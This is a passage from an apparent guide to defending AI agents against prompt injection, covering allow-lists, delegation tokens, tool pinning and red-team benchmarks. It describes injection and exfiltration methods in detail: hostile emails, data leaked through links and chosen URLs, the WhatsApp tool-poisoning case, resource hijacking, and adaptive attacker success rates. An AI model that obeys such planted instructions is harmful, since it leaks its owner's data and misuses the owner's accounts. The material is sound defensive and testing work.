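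Collecting more attack examples isn't enough. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports a case where training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of the same attack repeated many times.

### The Claude Opus 5 browser tests

More recent results look much better for the defender. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports tests in 129 web environments that the company had kept out of training. Professional testers supplied the attacks. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always saw the attack, made ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the attack had worked. Attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without safeguards, spread over 11 environments, and in none with safeguards.

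The safeguards were an input scanner and an action blocker, the same kind of automatic approver that Claude Code uses. An attack had to get past both, so if each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get through.

Anthropic says that the two layers fail independently. This is plausible because they examine different things, but the test had both layers on or both off, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether they tend to miss the same attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the zero result applies only with auto mode on, the setting that adds the blocker. Anthropic's Claude Cowork always uses the scanner, so running it without auto mode gives partial protection that this test didn't measure.

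Results from the older Opus 4.8 are stronger evidence that the safeguards work, because that model was easier to attack. The safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Earlier safeguards were much less effective. In 2025 tests of Anthropic's browser extension, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic said at the time that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

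### What zero out of 129 can show

A result of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose each scenario is an independent draw from all the attack scenarios an agent might meet, and an attacker would succeed in a fraction p of them. The chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios is (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

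(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

The test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an attacker who succeeds in about one scenario in 44 (2.3%). Making ten attempts in each scenario doesn't lower this bound much. It would fall to 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent, but repeated attempts in the same environment are too similar to count as independent.

The 2.3% bound may be too low. Zorz's warning about repeated attacks applies here. If the 129 scenarios contained only 30 truly different attacks, the bound would be about 9.5%, although nothing in the system card shows that the scenarios were repetitive. Anthropic also selected the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what agents meet on the web. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but an adaptive attacker tries to find attacks that don't.

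The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Anthropic repeated the browser test with 110 scenarios, and again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with both safeguards on. But the testers had developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them, so the result doesn't show how well Opus 5 and its safeguards would resist attacks designed for them.

The same card reports a much harder test on programming tasks. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without a scanner, 91% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. With the scanner, 18% did, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario, so the scanner offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. The test didn't include the action blocker, and Anthropic considers the set-up far more generous than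 a real attacker could expect.

Some attacks also contain no hostile instruction for a scanner to find. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes one by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time. The coding agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran an ordinary-looking program that loaded a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the action blocker rejected the clean-up command. Rehberger concluded that people should run unattended agents in a sandbox, keep credentials away from them, monitor them and restrict their network connections.

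### Checking destinations

Egress filtering restricts where a system may send data or connect. It usually relies on an allow-list, which permits only the listed destinations, tools or values.

A company normally enforces the list with a proxy, a server that makes connections on the agent's behalf. The sandbox blocks every other route to the network. When the agent requests a web page, the proxy connects only if the page's host (the computer or service that supplies it) is on the list. If the page redirects to another host, the proxy checks that one too. The proxy also has to handle the lookups that turn host names into network addresses, because a lookup can carry data to whoever runs the domain.

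Checking the destination is the firewall idea that transfers best to agents. Like a packet's address, a host name or email address determines where the data goes, so an attacker can't fake it without sending the data somewhere else. The check is a comparison that ordinary code can make. Even if a hijacked model argues persuasively for sending a contract to a stranger, the argument has no effect because the proxy or mail tool checks only the address.

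The rarity of attacks doesn't cause the same problem for an allow-list as it does for a scanner. An allow-list can block a legitimate new destination, but only until the owner adds it, whereas a scanner may keep flagging the same kind of harmless email indefinitely.

However, the list has to be narrow. An entry that permits every address belonging to a cloud-hosting company also permits any server that an attacker rents there. The list also has to cover actions, not just connections. A proxy that lets the assistant reach its mail server can't distinguish a message to a colleague from a message to an attacker, because both go through the same server, so the mail tool has to check the recipient.

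### An allow-list for the office assistant

The table gives a possible list for the office assistant. Web access differs between sessions because an assistant that has read private mail needs tighter limits than one that has read only public pages.

| Channel | Allowed | Refused | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | The owner's own server | Every other model service | Someone breaks into that server |
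| Email | Recipients in the address book, and for contracts only named colleagues | Other recipients, unless the owner approves the message | A criminal controls a permitted contact's mailbox |
| Mail settings | Nothing | New forwarding rules, and changes to the address book | The owner makes a harmful change by hand |
| Calendar | Entries in the owner's calendar, with guests from the address book | Other guests | An invitation reveals something to a permitted guest |
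| Web, with private data in the session | Reading pages on a few named sites, such as a delivery company's | Other hosts, forms and uploads | A permitted site learns something from the requests |
| Web, for public research | Any public page, with no mailbox, notes or logins available | Forms, uploads and program downloads | Sites learn what the owner is researching |
| Answers shown to the owner | Text, and images from the company's own server | All other images | The owner opens a link that contains private data |
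| Skills and packages | Copies that the owner has checked and stored | Marketplaces and code-sharing sites | A checked copy turns out to be hostile |

Suppose the supplier's email hijacks the assistant while it has access to the mailbox. The assistant finds the contract and tries to email it to the attacker, but the mail tool blocks the message because the address isn't on its list. The injected text may also include instructions to add the address to the address book, invite it to a meeting with the contract in the description, or request a web page whose address contains the contract. The list blocks all three. Restricting only the mail tool would have stopped the first attempt but not the meeting invitation or the web request.

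An allow-list makes data theft much harder and stops promptware from fetching new instructions from a host that isn't on the list. It doesn't prevent damage within the permitted systems. A hijacked assistant could still delete mail or write a misleading summary if it had the tools.

The harness should be careful how it reports a refusal. Tabstack, a browsing agent, blocks pages from unknown hosts and shows the user a notice explaining how to proceed. It keeps the notice out of the model's context so that a hostile page can't use the agent to persuade the user to turn off the firewall.

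### Lists that change with the request

A permanent list has to include everyone the assistant might ever write to, far more people than any single task requires. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) instead takes the permitted values from the user's request. As in the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to its write calls, such as sending a message, before it reads any tool result. Ordinary code then allows a call only if the user stated every value that determines whom or what the call affects, such as the recipient or the amount.

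If the owner writes "send Friday's agenda to dana@company.example", the message can go only to that address. A hostile email can't add a recipient or a second message. In tests with 15 open-weight models, no attack succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo episodes. This result is more reassuring than the zero in 129, partly because the sample is larger but mainly because the code enforces a rule that an attacker can't reword.

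Agents using CapLite completed only 29% of their tasks while under attack, compared with 27% for CaMeL in the same tests. Most of the models were small, so larger ones might plan better. But some tasks conflict with the rule itself. For example, an owner might ask the assistant to pay an invoice without stating the amount, or to reply to the last email without naming the recipient. The owner would then have to look up and type the missing value, which would at least give them a chance to notice something wrong.

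### Links that carry data out

Many sites put data, such as a search term or customer number, at the end of a web address, and the site's server receives it with the request. An attacker can use the same feature to collect stolen data. Images are especially risky because they can load without a click, as in EchoLeak.

The harness can check the host of every image against the allow-list, or display no images. A link normally sends nothing until someone opens it, but the owner may open it without noticing that its long address ends with a few lines of a contract. The harness can show the whole address, remove the part after the host and page name, or refuse links that the model has composed itself. Some software opens every link in a message to fetch a preview, without waiting for a click, so the owner should turn previews off.

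These checks can break legitimate links. For example, a parcel-tracking link won't work without the tracking number at the end of its address. The owner can allow such details for a few trusted hosts and remove them everywhere else.

### When the agent must browse freely

An assistant that researches new suppliers can't work from a short list of websites, because nobody knows beforehand which ones it will need. But an assistant that can visit any site can also send a request to an attacker's site. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each tool in a browser agent, such as those for fetching pages, reading files or looking through the browsing history, moves data between areas with different levels of trust. An agent with all of these tools can carry private data from one site or file to another.

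The harness can reduce the risk by opening only addresses that the owner typed or that already appeared in search results or on a page. The model then can't add the contract's text to an address it makes up, but it can still leak data through its choice of link. If a hostile page has 1,000 links and an injected instruction tells the agent which one to open for each three-digit number, one visit can reveal three digits. Two visits could reveal a six-digit login code. Leaking a whole contract this way would take thousands of visits, which a limit on the number of requests could prevent.

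Following the Rule of Two and keeping private data out of any session with open web access is safer. Some tasks need both and can't be done this way in one session, such as comparing a confidential offer with prices on unfamiliar websites. The owner could give the agent only the product names and quantities for the web search, then have the offer compared with the results in a second session without web access.

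### Permitted services that relay messages

An allow-list of hosts also protects less when strangers can use a permitted service. Mail providers, chat services, shared documents and code-sharing sites all let one account pass data to another. The proxy cannot distinguish a message to the attacker's account from any other connection to the service. Some malware already hides its traffic inside AI services this way.

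SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the company Invariant Labs. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and a hostile tool that claimed to offer a random fact each day. The hostile tool later changed its description to include instructions for using WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to a phone number the attacker controlled. The data left through WhatsApp, which the user had approved, so a list of permitted hosts would not have stopped it.

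The list therefore has to include accounts within the service. A WhatsApp tool can accept only phone numbers from the owner's contacts, and a document tool can refuse to share files outside the company. The harness should also attach the owner's login itself and reject any others. Otherwise, injected text could give the agent the attacker's login for a permitted storage service and have it upload files to the attacker's account.

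Some services don't let the owner limit the agent to specific recipients or accounts. An owner who allows one of these services should treat it as open to the whole internet and keep it out of any session that can read the mailbox.

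## Verifying who gives the orders and who supplied the tools

An allow-list controls where the office assistant can send data, but the assistant also needs a way to tell whose requests to carry out. Orders may reach it through a chat group, an email or another company's agent, and most people who can contact it have no right to command it. Authentication means checking who someone is, and authorisation means deciding what that person may do. The harness has to do both, and so does any outside service that receives the assistant's requests. Tools need similar checks, because their suppliers can influence the assistant through them.

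### Strangers who simply ask

In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an attack they call resource hijacking. The attacker asks an agent to use a valuable resource for the attacker's own task, but never obtains the resource itself. For example, an agent may refuse to reveal the key to a paid model but agree to run many queries with it.

The researchers had a language model write 300 scenarios, with three requests for each. The scenarios covered six kinds of resource: computing hardware, credentials, budgets and quotas, identity and reputation, private information, and channels such as company email. The agent, OpenClaw, handled each request in a simulated workspace that logged its actions, so an agent that only claimed to have carried out a request didn't count as hijacked. For comparison, the researchers also had the attacker ask for the resource itself, with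 everything else unchanged.

| Model running OpenClaw | Attacker asks for the resource | Attacker asks the agent to use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |

Attacks on Gemini failed mostly because it didn't use the resource. Safety concerns explained only 4.8% of these failures, compared with about half for each of the other models, so Gemini's lower rate doesn't mean it was more careful.

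When DeepSeek ran in OpenAI's Codex instead of OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in 72.3% of attempts. But the researchers had turned off Codex's approval prompts and sandbox, so this isn't a test of its usual protections. They also tried the attack on two of their own live agents. One, on the agents' social network Moltbook, used its paid model to run an evaluation for a stranger. The other, in a group on the chat service Lark, trained a model for someone who had no right to use its computing hardware.

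The benchmark delivered each request as the user's own message, and the ordinary OpenClaw set-up gave the model no trusted information about who had sent it. An agent built to help its user can be expected to comply with such requests. With DeepSeek, OpenClaw carried out 84.1% of the attackers' tasks and 90.4% of a matching set of tasks from the resource's owner. The study therefore mainly shows what happens when a harness presents strangers' requests as the owner's.

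### Checking the requester outside the model

Zeng and colleagues built ResGate, a defence that checks a request before the agent starts work. A small model identifies what kind of resource the request involves and what the requester wants to do with it. Ordinary code then looks up the requester's authenticated identity in a fixed list of permissions. The identity comes from the harness, so writing "I am authorised" in the request has no effect.

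| Protection for OpenClaw with DeepSeek | Attacks that succeeded | Owner's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| A written policy in the agent's instructions | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| AgentDoG, a safety framework for agents | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | 23.6% | 89.3% |

The written policy and LlamaFirewall stopped some attacks but also blocked much of the owner's work. ResGate did better because it took into account who was making the request. The test made this distinction easy because one authorised user could do everything and strangers could only check a resource's status. Any attack that got past ResGate must therefore have done so because the small model misjudged the request. This happened most with attacks seeking private information, 58.7% of which still succeeded, perhaps because a request to read a document looks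 ordinary.

An assistant with one owner can avoid this weakness by refusing orders from everyone else, which doesn't require a model to classify anything. Pirch and colleagues describe the gateway, the part of the harness that would enforce this rule. It receives messages and decides who may talk to the agent, using a list of permitted accounts or a pairing procedure that links the owner's account to the agent. The supplier's email can still enter the context as material to read, but it can't start a task. If several people share an agent, the harness should also give each of them a separate session.

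Neither ResGate nor the gateway helps if the owner asks the assistant to summarise their email and a hostile message then hijacks the assistant. ResGate checks only the opening request, which came from the owner.

### What a delegation token contains

An outside service can't detect the owner logging in to the agent, so it needs other evidence that the owner approved a request. Many people solve this by sharing their own password with the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff article from August 2026, warns that the service then can't distinguish the agent from the person. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates it.

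A delegation token is a digital document listing what an agent may do on someone's behalf. An authorisation server, which both sides trust, issues the token after the owner logs in and agrees. The server digitally signs the token with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the token since. Many such systems use OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password.

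Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a signed contract to Dana's office by courier, for no more than €40. The assistant gives the booking to a sub-agent, another agent that does part of a task. The token that finally reaches the courier company might contain the following:

```
on behalf of:   the owner
used by:        delivery agent, acting for the office assistant
accepted by:    the courier company
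permits:        one delivery to Dana's office, up to €40
expires:        10:15 today
tied to:        the delivery agent's key
```

The third line stops anyone who steals the token from using it at another company. The fourth is more detailed than a traditional OAuth permission, which might just allow "bookings". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows this detail.

An ordinary bearer token works for whoever presents it. With proof of possession, the agent must also sign each request with its own private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. The token should also expire soon after the job is done. This is awkward for overnight tasks, because the harness has to renew the token while the owner is asleep.

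### From the owner to the courier

The request passes through four checks:

1. **The owner to the assistant.** The gateway checks the owner's login. The harness records the owner's identity separately from the text of the request.
2. **The assistant to the authorisation server.** The server checks the assistant's identity and the owner's consent, then issues a token for one delivery.
3. **The assistant to the delivery agent.** The assistant obtains a second token, tied to the delivery agent's key, and signs its instruction. The delivery agent checks that the signature is valid, that the instruction is addressed to it, and that it hasn't already received the same one. Without this last check, someone could copy an old order and send it again.
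4. **The delivery agent to the courier company.** The company checks the server's signature, the expiry time, the proof of possession, and whether the booking fits the limits.

Permissions must never grow along the way. If P stands for the set of actions that each party may take, then

P(delivery agent) ⊆ P(assistant) ⊆ P(owner).

For example, the assistant may be able to read the owner's calendar, but the delivery agent doesn't need to, so its token doesn't include that permission.

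Standards are least settled for an agent that delegates to a second agent, which then calls a third. According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, OAuth can support one party acting for another but doesn't fully cover this case. The record of who is responsible and what they may do can break up along the chain. NIST mentions a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that would carry this information from one call to the next and help ensure that permissions narrow along the way.

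The courier company doesn't need to know the whole chain. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Knowing which software is calling does little to help the service decide whether to allow the request.

Flanagan also distinguishes the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. If every copy of an assistant shares an identifier, a courier company that detects one hijacked copy can't block it without blocking all the others. If each copy has its own permanent identifier, companies can compare their records and piece together what its owner has been doing. In Flanagan's example, this could reveal to current clients that the owner is looking for new work. An identifier that lasts for one task would give the owner more privacy, but the owner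 would need to record which identifier belonged to which task. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that NIST has asked the public whether agent identities should be fixed or temporary.

### Valid signatures from hijacked agents

Authentication on computer networks has long had a similar limitation. A company laptop can use a certificate to prove its identity to the office network, but malware on the laptop can use the same certificate. Authentication only shows which machine is connecting, so the company needs other evidence that nobody has taken it over. This limitation is more serious for agents, because one email can be enough to hijack them.

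Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's hostile email before it requests the courier token, and the hidden passage gives a false address for Dana's office. The assistant requests a token for a delivery to that address. The server issues it, the delivery agent verifies the assistant's signature, and the courier takes the contract to the attacker. Signature checks and proof of possession don't stop this attack, because the attacker is using the real assistant with its real key. To prevent it, the harness has to take the destination from the owner's address book, or the owner has to confirm it, before the server issues the token.

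An agent can also pass on hostile text without being hijacked. In Alhindi's invoice test, signatures on the agents' messages would have correctly identified each sender, but the attacker's note would still have reached the coordinator. Email has the same problem. A mail server can sign outgoing messages to prove which domain they came from, but it will also sign a message from a criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

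Signatures can still make other defences more reliable. The harness has to identify who sent a message to apply the privilege rule that David C quotes, and a signature is better evidence of the sender than a name at the bottom of an email, and much better than the style of the text. However, the harness has to keep quoted material in a separate field with its own source label, so that a stranger's words don't gain the privileges of the colleague who forwarded them. Peters-Gill and colleagues separated instructions from variables in a similar way.

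### NIST and the internet standards bodies

Most standards for ordinary tokens already exist, but those specific to agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on identifying and authorising agents, auditing their actions and limiting prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

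NIST has since published a set of principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but the project is still being planned. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI" for "super intelligence"), invites comments to help NIST draft a project description.

NIST is further along with tokens, having finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, 2026). Agent owners can use this guidance now, because a hijacked or careless agent can leak a token just as other software can. But the US government has no shared identity system for its own agents, as the official Doug Cossa acknowledged in August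 (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents in several groups at its San Francisco meeting. Flanagan lists the OAuth group, a group on identity for software that runs across several systems, and an exploratory session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. She suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as developing them.

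### Protocols for tools, agents and bots

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. Its June 2025 revision uses OAuth for tools on remote servers and requires each server to reject tokens issued for another, so that a weather server, for example, doesn't accept a token meant for an email server. But the revision left authorisation optional, so an owner can't assume that every tool that supports MCP uses it.

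MCP also includes a feature called elicitation, which lets the software request more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to request a password, and the agent could then impersonate the user. The protocol's documentation advises against requesting sensitive information this way. Users should enter passwords only on the service's own login page, even if the agent displays a request for one.

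Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is a protocol for communication between agents. Each agent publishes a card describing its abilities and how callers must authenticate. The publisher can sign the card so that callers can detect changes to it, but an agent with a valid card may still be hijacked. Zhang and colleagues observed in May 2025 that MCP and A2A mainly dealt with authentication, authorisation and network connections, and paid less attention to manipulated instructions. As the courier example suggests, a protocol can verify every participant and still deliver a false address.

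Websites also have trouble verifying who runs the bots that visit them, because a bot normally identifies itself with a line of text that any other program can copy. With signed web requests, the bot's operator publishes a public key, and the bot signs parts of each request, such as the site's name and the time. The site can then check which operator sent the request. The IETF published a general standard for signing web requests in 2024, and one of its groups has been adapting the method for bots.

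A signature would let a delivery company recognise the owner's assistant and block impostors. But Reyzelman argues in *Intent, Not Identity* (2026) that identifying an agent doesn't settle whether a website should let it in. A well-known company's agent may be working for a dishonest customer, or may have just read a hostile page, so the site still needs to limit what each visitor can do.

### Signing and pinning tools

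Publishers can sign tools and skills too. Before loading a tool, the harness checks the signature against the publisher's public key to see whether anyone has altered the files since signing. But a criminal can sign a hostile skill, including one registered under a name that agents tend to invent, so the owner needs a list of trusted publishers and the full name of each tool.

Version pinning means accepting only one exact version of a tool. The harness stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the tool's files, and won't load the tool if the hash changes. The hash should cover the tool's description as well as its code. Pinning the description would have caught the altered tool in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration.

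With pinning, the owner doesn't receive security fixes until someone checks and approves a new version. A pinned skill can also contain instructions to fetch its latest steps from a web page, which lets the page's author change what the skill does without changing its files. Tools that run on someone else's server are even harder to pin, because the harness can fingerprint a tool's description but not the program behind it.

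One tool can also interfere with another after installation. Pirch and colleagues explain that a hostile skill could overwrite a helper script or change where the computer looks for programs. When the agent called a trusted tool by name, it would then run the attacker's version. They recommend that the harness keep a list of tools that skills can't change, record where each tool came from, and check the inputs to every call. NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox, still allowed skills to redirect trusted tools.

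### Reviewing skills before and after installation

Someone who reviews a skill before installation can read its scripts and look for unexpected downloads or requests for credentials. But Pirch and colleagues note that the model chooses which tools to call as it follows a skill's instructions, so the steps aren't fixed as they are in a program. The choices can change with the task, the context or the model used. A skill that behaves well in one test may therefore behave differently when the assistant handles real mail.

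For this reason, they suggest that each skill declare the permissions it needs and that the harness enforce them at every call. A weather skill, for example, should have no access to the mailbox. Reviewers then have a short list of permissions to check, and a hostile instruction they miss can do less damage. Few agents offer such fine control. Even IronClaw, the security-focused agent, had only four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools.

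Registries can review skills before listing them and remove any that turn out to be malicious, though they have many to check. Pirch and colleagues cite marketplaces with more than a million skills, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Removing a skill prevents new installations from that registry but doesn't by itself delete the copies people already have.

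The harness can record each installed skill's full name, publisher, version and hash, and regularly compare this record with the registry's list of removed skills. If an installed skill is on the list, the harness should stop loading it and tell the owner. An owner who keeps checked copies in a private store needs this record even more, because those copies keep working after the registry removes the original.

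## Testing whether the defences hold

An owner who has restricted the office assistant's permissions, filtered its traffic and checked its tools still doesn't know how well these defences work together. The most direct way to find out is to attack the assistant before a criminal does. Network engineers call this penetration testing, and AI developers usually call it red teaming. Testers need to repeat each attack, because a model can respond differently each time it reads the same email.

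### A test for the office assistant

The owner should test a copy of the assistant that has the same model, harness, tools and defences, but invented mail and fake contracts. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the harmful outcomes. These might be sending the contract to a stranger, revealing a login code, inviting an outsider to a private meeting, and saving a false preference in the notes. A program should check whether each one happened, for instance by searching the test mail server for the contract. The assistant's own account of its actions isn't reliable enough.
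2. Plant the attacks where the assistant will meet them, such as in an email, an invitation, a web page, a shared document, a tool description or an old note. The tester should confirm that the assistant read the text, because an email it never opened doesn't test the defences.
3. Let the attackers adapt. They should know which defences they face, see how each attempt failed, and rewrite it.
4. Repeat each attack as many times as a real attacker could try before someone noticed.
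5. Measure useful work. The tester sets ordinary tasks with the defences on and off, and counts how many the assistant completes and how often it interrupts the owner. Otherwise an assistant that refused everything would pass.

Combining four outcomes with six hiding places gives 24 scenarios, or 1,200 runs at 50 attempts per scenario. Even if every attack failed, the test couldn't rule out an attacker who would succeed in about 12% of similar scenarios. The same calculation gave 2.3% for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios.

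### The January 2025 experiment

This way of testing agents draws heavily on an experiment that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published in January 2025. The experiment used AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack, each with its own tools. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. While working on the user task, the agent reads data that contains the attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

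The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. On workspace tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

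CAISI also looked at five injection tasks separately and found that an average can hide the most important results. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, and the average success rate was 57%. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and could give an attacker control of the computer. The mass theft of files worked much less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email, so even a low success rate may be unacceptable.

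When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. AgentDojo normally tests each attack only once, but a real attacker who has the owner's email address can usually send another message.

These percentages come from one older model, so they don't measure how vulnerable current agents are. But the experiment shows that new attacks can succeed very often even when published attacks rarely do.

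### Simple filters and fixed attacks

AgentDojo is still the usual benchmark for comparing defences, but critics object that simple filters do very well on such benchmarks. A filter only has to recognise the style of the benchmark's attacks, which is easier than recognising every way to hijack an agent. The PIGuard scanner, for example, got a perfect score against Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack but failed in most scenarios against their adaptive one.

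Liu's results suggest that PIGuard got that score partly by flagging a lot of harmless material, which would also explain why the agent completed so few ordinary tasks. A tester who recorded only the attacks would have missed this.

The objection applies less to designs such as CaMeL, which enforce rules in code and so depend less on an attack's wording. Their scores can still be too high if someone wrote the policies with the benchmark's attacks in mind. The scoring can also be wrong. CAISI's staff had to fix several bugs in the standard scenarios, and Garby and colleagues found that AgentDojo counted some harmless quotations as successful attacks.

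A fixed benchmark is a useful first check, because a defence that fails against published attacks isn't ready. It becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The benchmark builds on a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people tried to hijack agents. The edition that Anthropic reported in July 2026 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing or destroying data, compromising a computer and making unintended payments.

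The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The differences between companies are large. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is more often than at least one of 15 attempts succeeded on Opus 5. The Claude models also ran without extra safeguards, whereas the other companies' public services may have included some.

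However, Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the comparison, so a buyer should look for similar results from someone without a model to sell. The attacks are also fixed, and people wrote them for the models in the competition. Those models tend to do worse than the others because some attacks work especially well on them, so Anthropic warned that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of those models, wasn't comparable. A low score shows that a model resists attacks that worked on other models, but someone targeting Opus 5 would write new ones.

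A later edition added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports a 15-attempt rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, up from 2.0% in July, although the model was the same. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Buyers can only compare scores from the same edition, so Fable 5.1's 1.0% isn't comparable with Opus 5's earlier 2.0%, which came from a different set of attacks.

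### Results by surface

A "surface" is the kind of environment an agent works in. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, while a computer-use agent looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. The next table, from the Fable 5.1 card, gives results without the scanner that Anthropic normally adds. Gray Swan used Shade, its trained attacker, for the coding and computer-use tests.

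| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.18% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
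| Browser | 10 | 2.09% of attempts, 7 of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |

How dangerous a surface looks depends on the attacks used to test it, so these results don't establish that any surface is inherently safer. Coding looks the most dangerous here, but the order reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, which used different attacks. Attackers there had 15 attempts at Fable 5.1 and succeeded in 0.3% of coding cases, compared with 4.1% of computer-use cases.

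The office assistant works mostly through tools such as mail search. The Gray Swan result for this surface was an encouraging 0.0%, but it comes from fixed attacks. Anthropic's tests with Shade cover coding and computer use, so they don't show what a trained attacker could do to an agent that works only through tools.

The coding results for Fable 5.1 also come mostly from the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters pass it any request they detect that may involve hacking. In the test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369, and none of those attacks succeeded. With the stronger version of Shade, every successful attack was again against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to one. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because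 the filters may have sent the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8.

Switching between models probably also explains why the older version of Shade succeeded more often against Opus 5 in the later test. In July, without switching, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios. In the later test, with switching, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and 27 scenarios. Its success rate against Sonnet 5, which never switches, stayed at about 0.3%. An owner who chooses a model for its resistance to injection should therefore find out when the provider substitutes another, and whether the harness can stop the task instead.

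Test results also depend on the model's settings. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in the Fable 5.1 card.

### Who publishes what

VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, but didn't separate them by surface or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google described improvements over its earlier models, but didn't publish absolute success rates by surface. When Opus 4.8 came out, VentureBeat again highlighted Anthropic's breakdown by surface, which it said other developers didn't provide.

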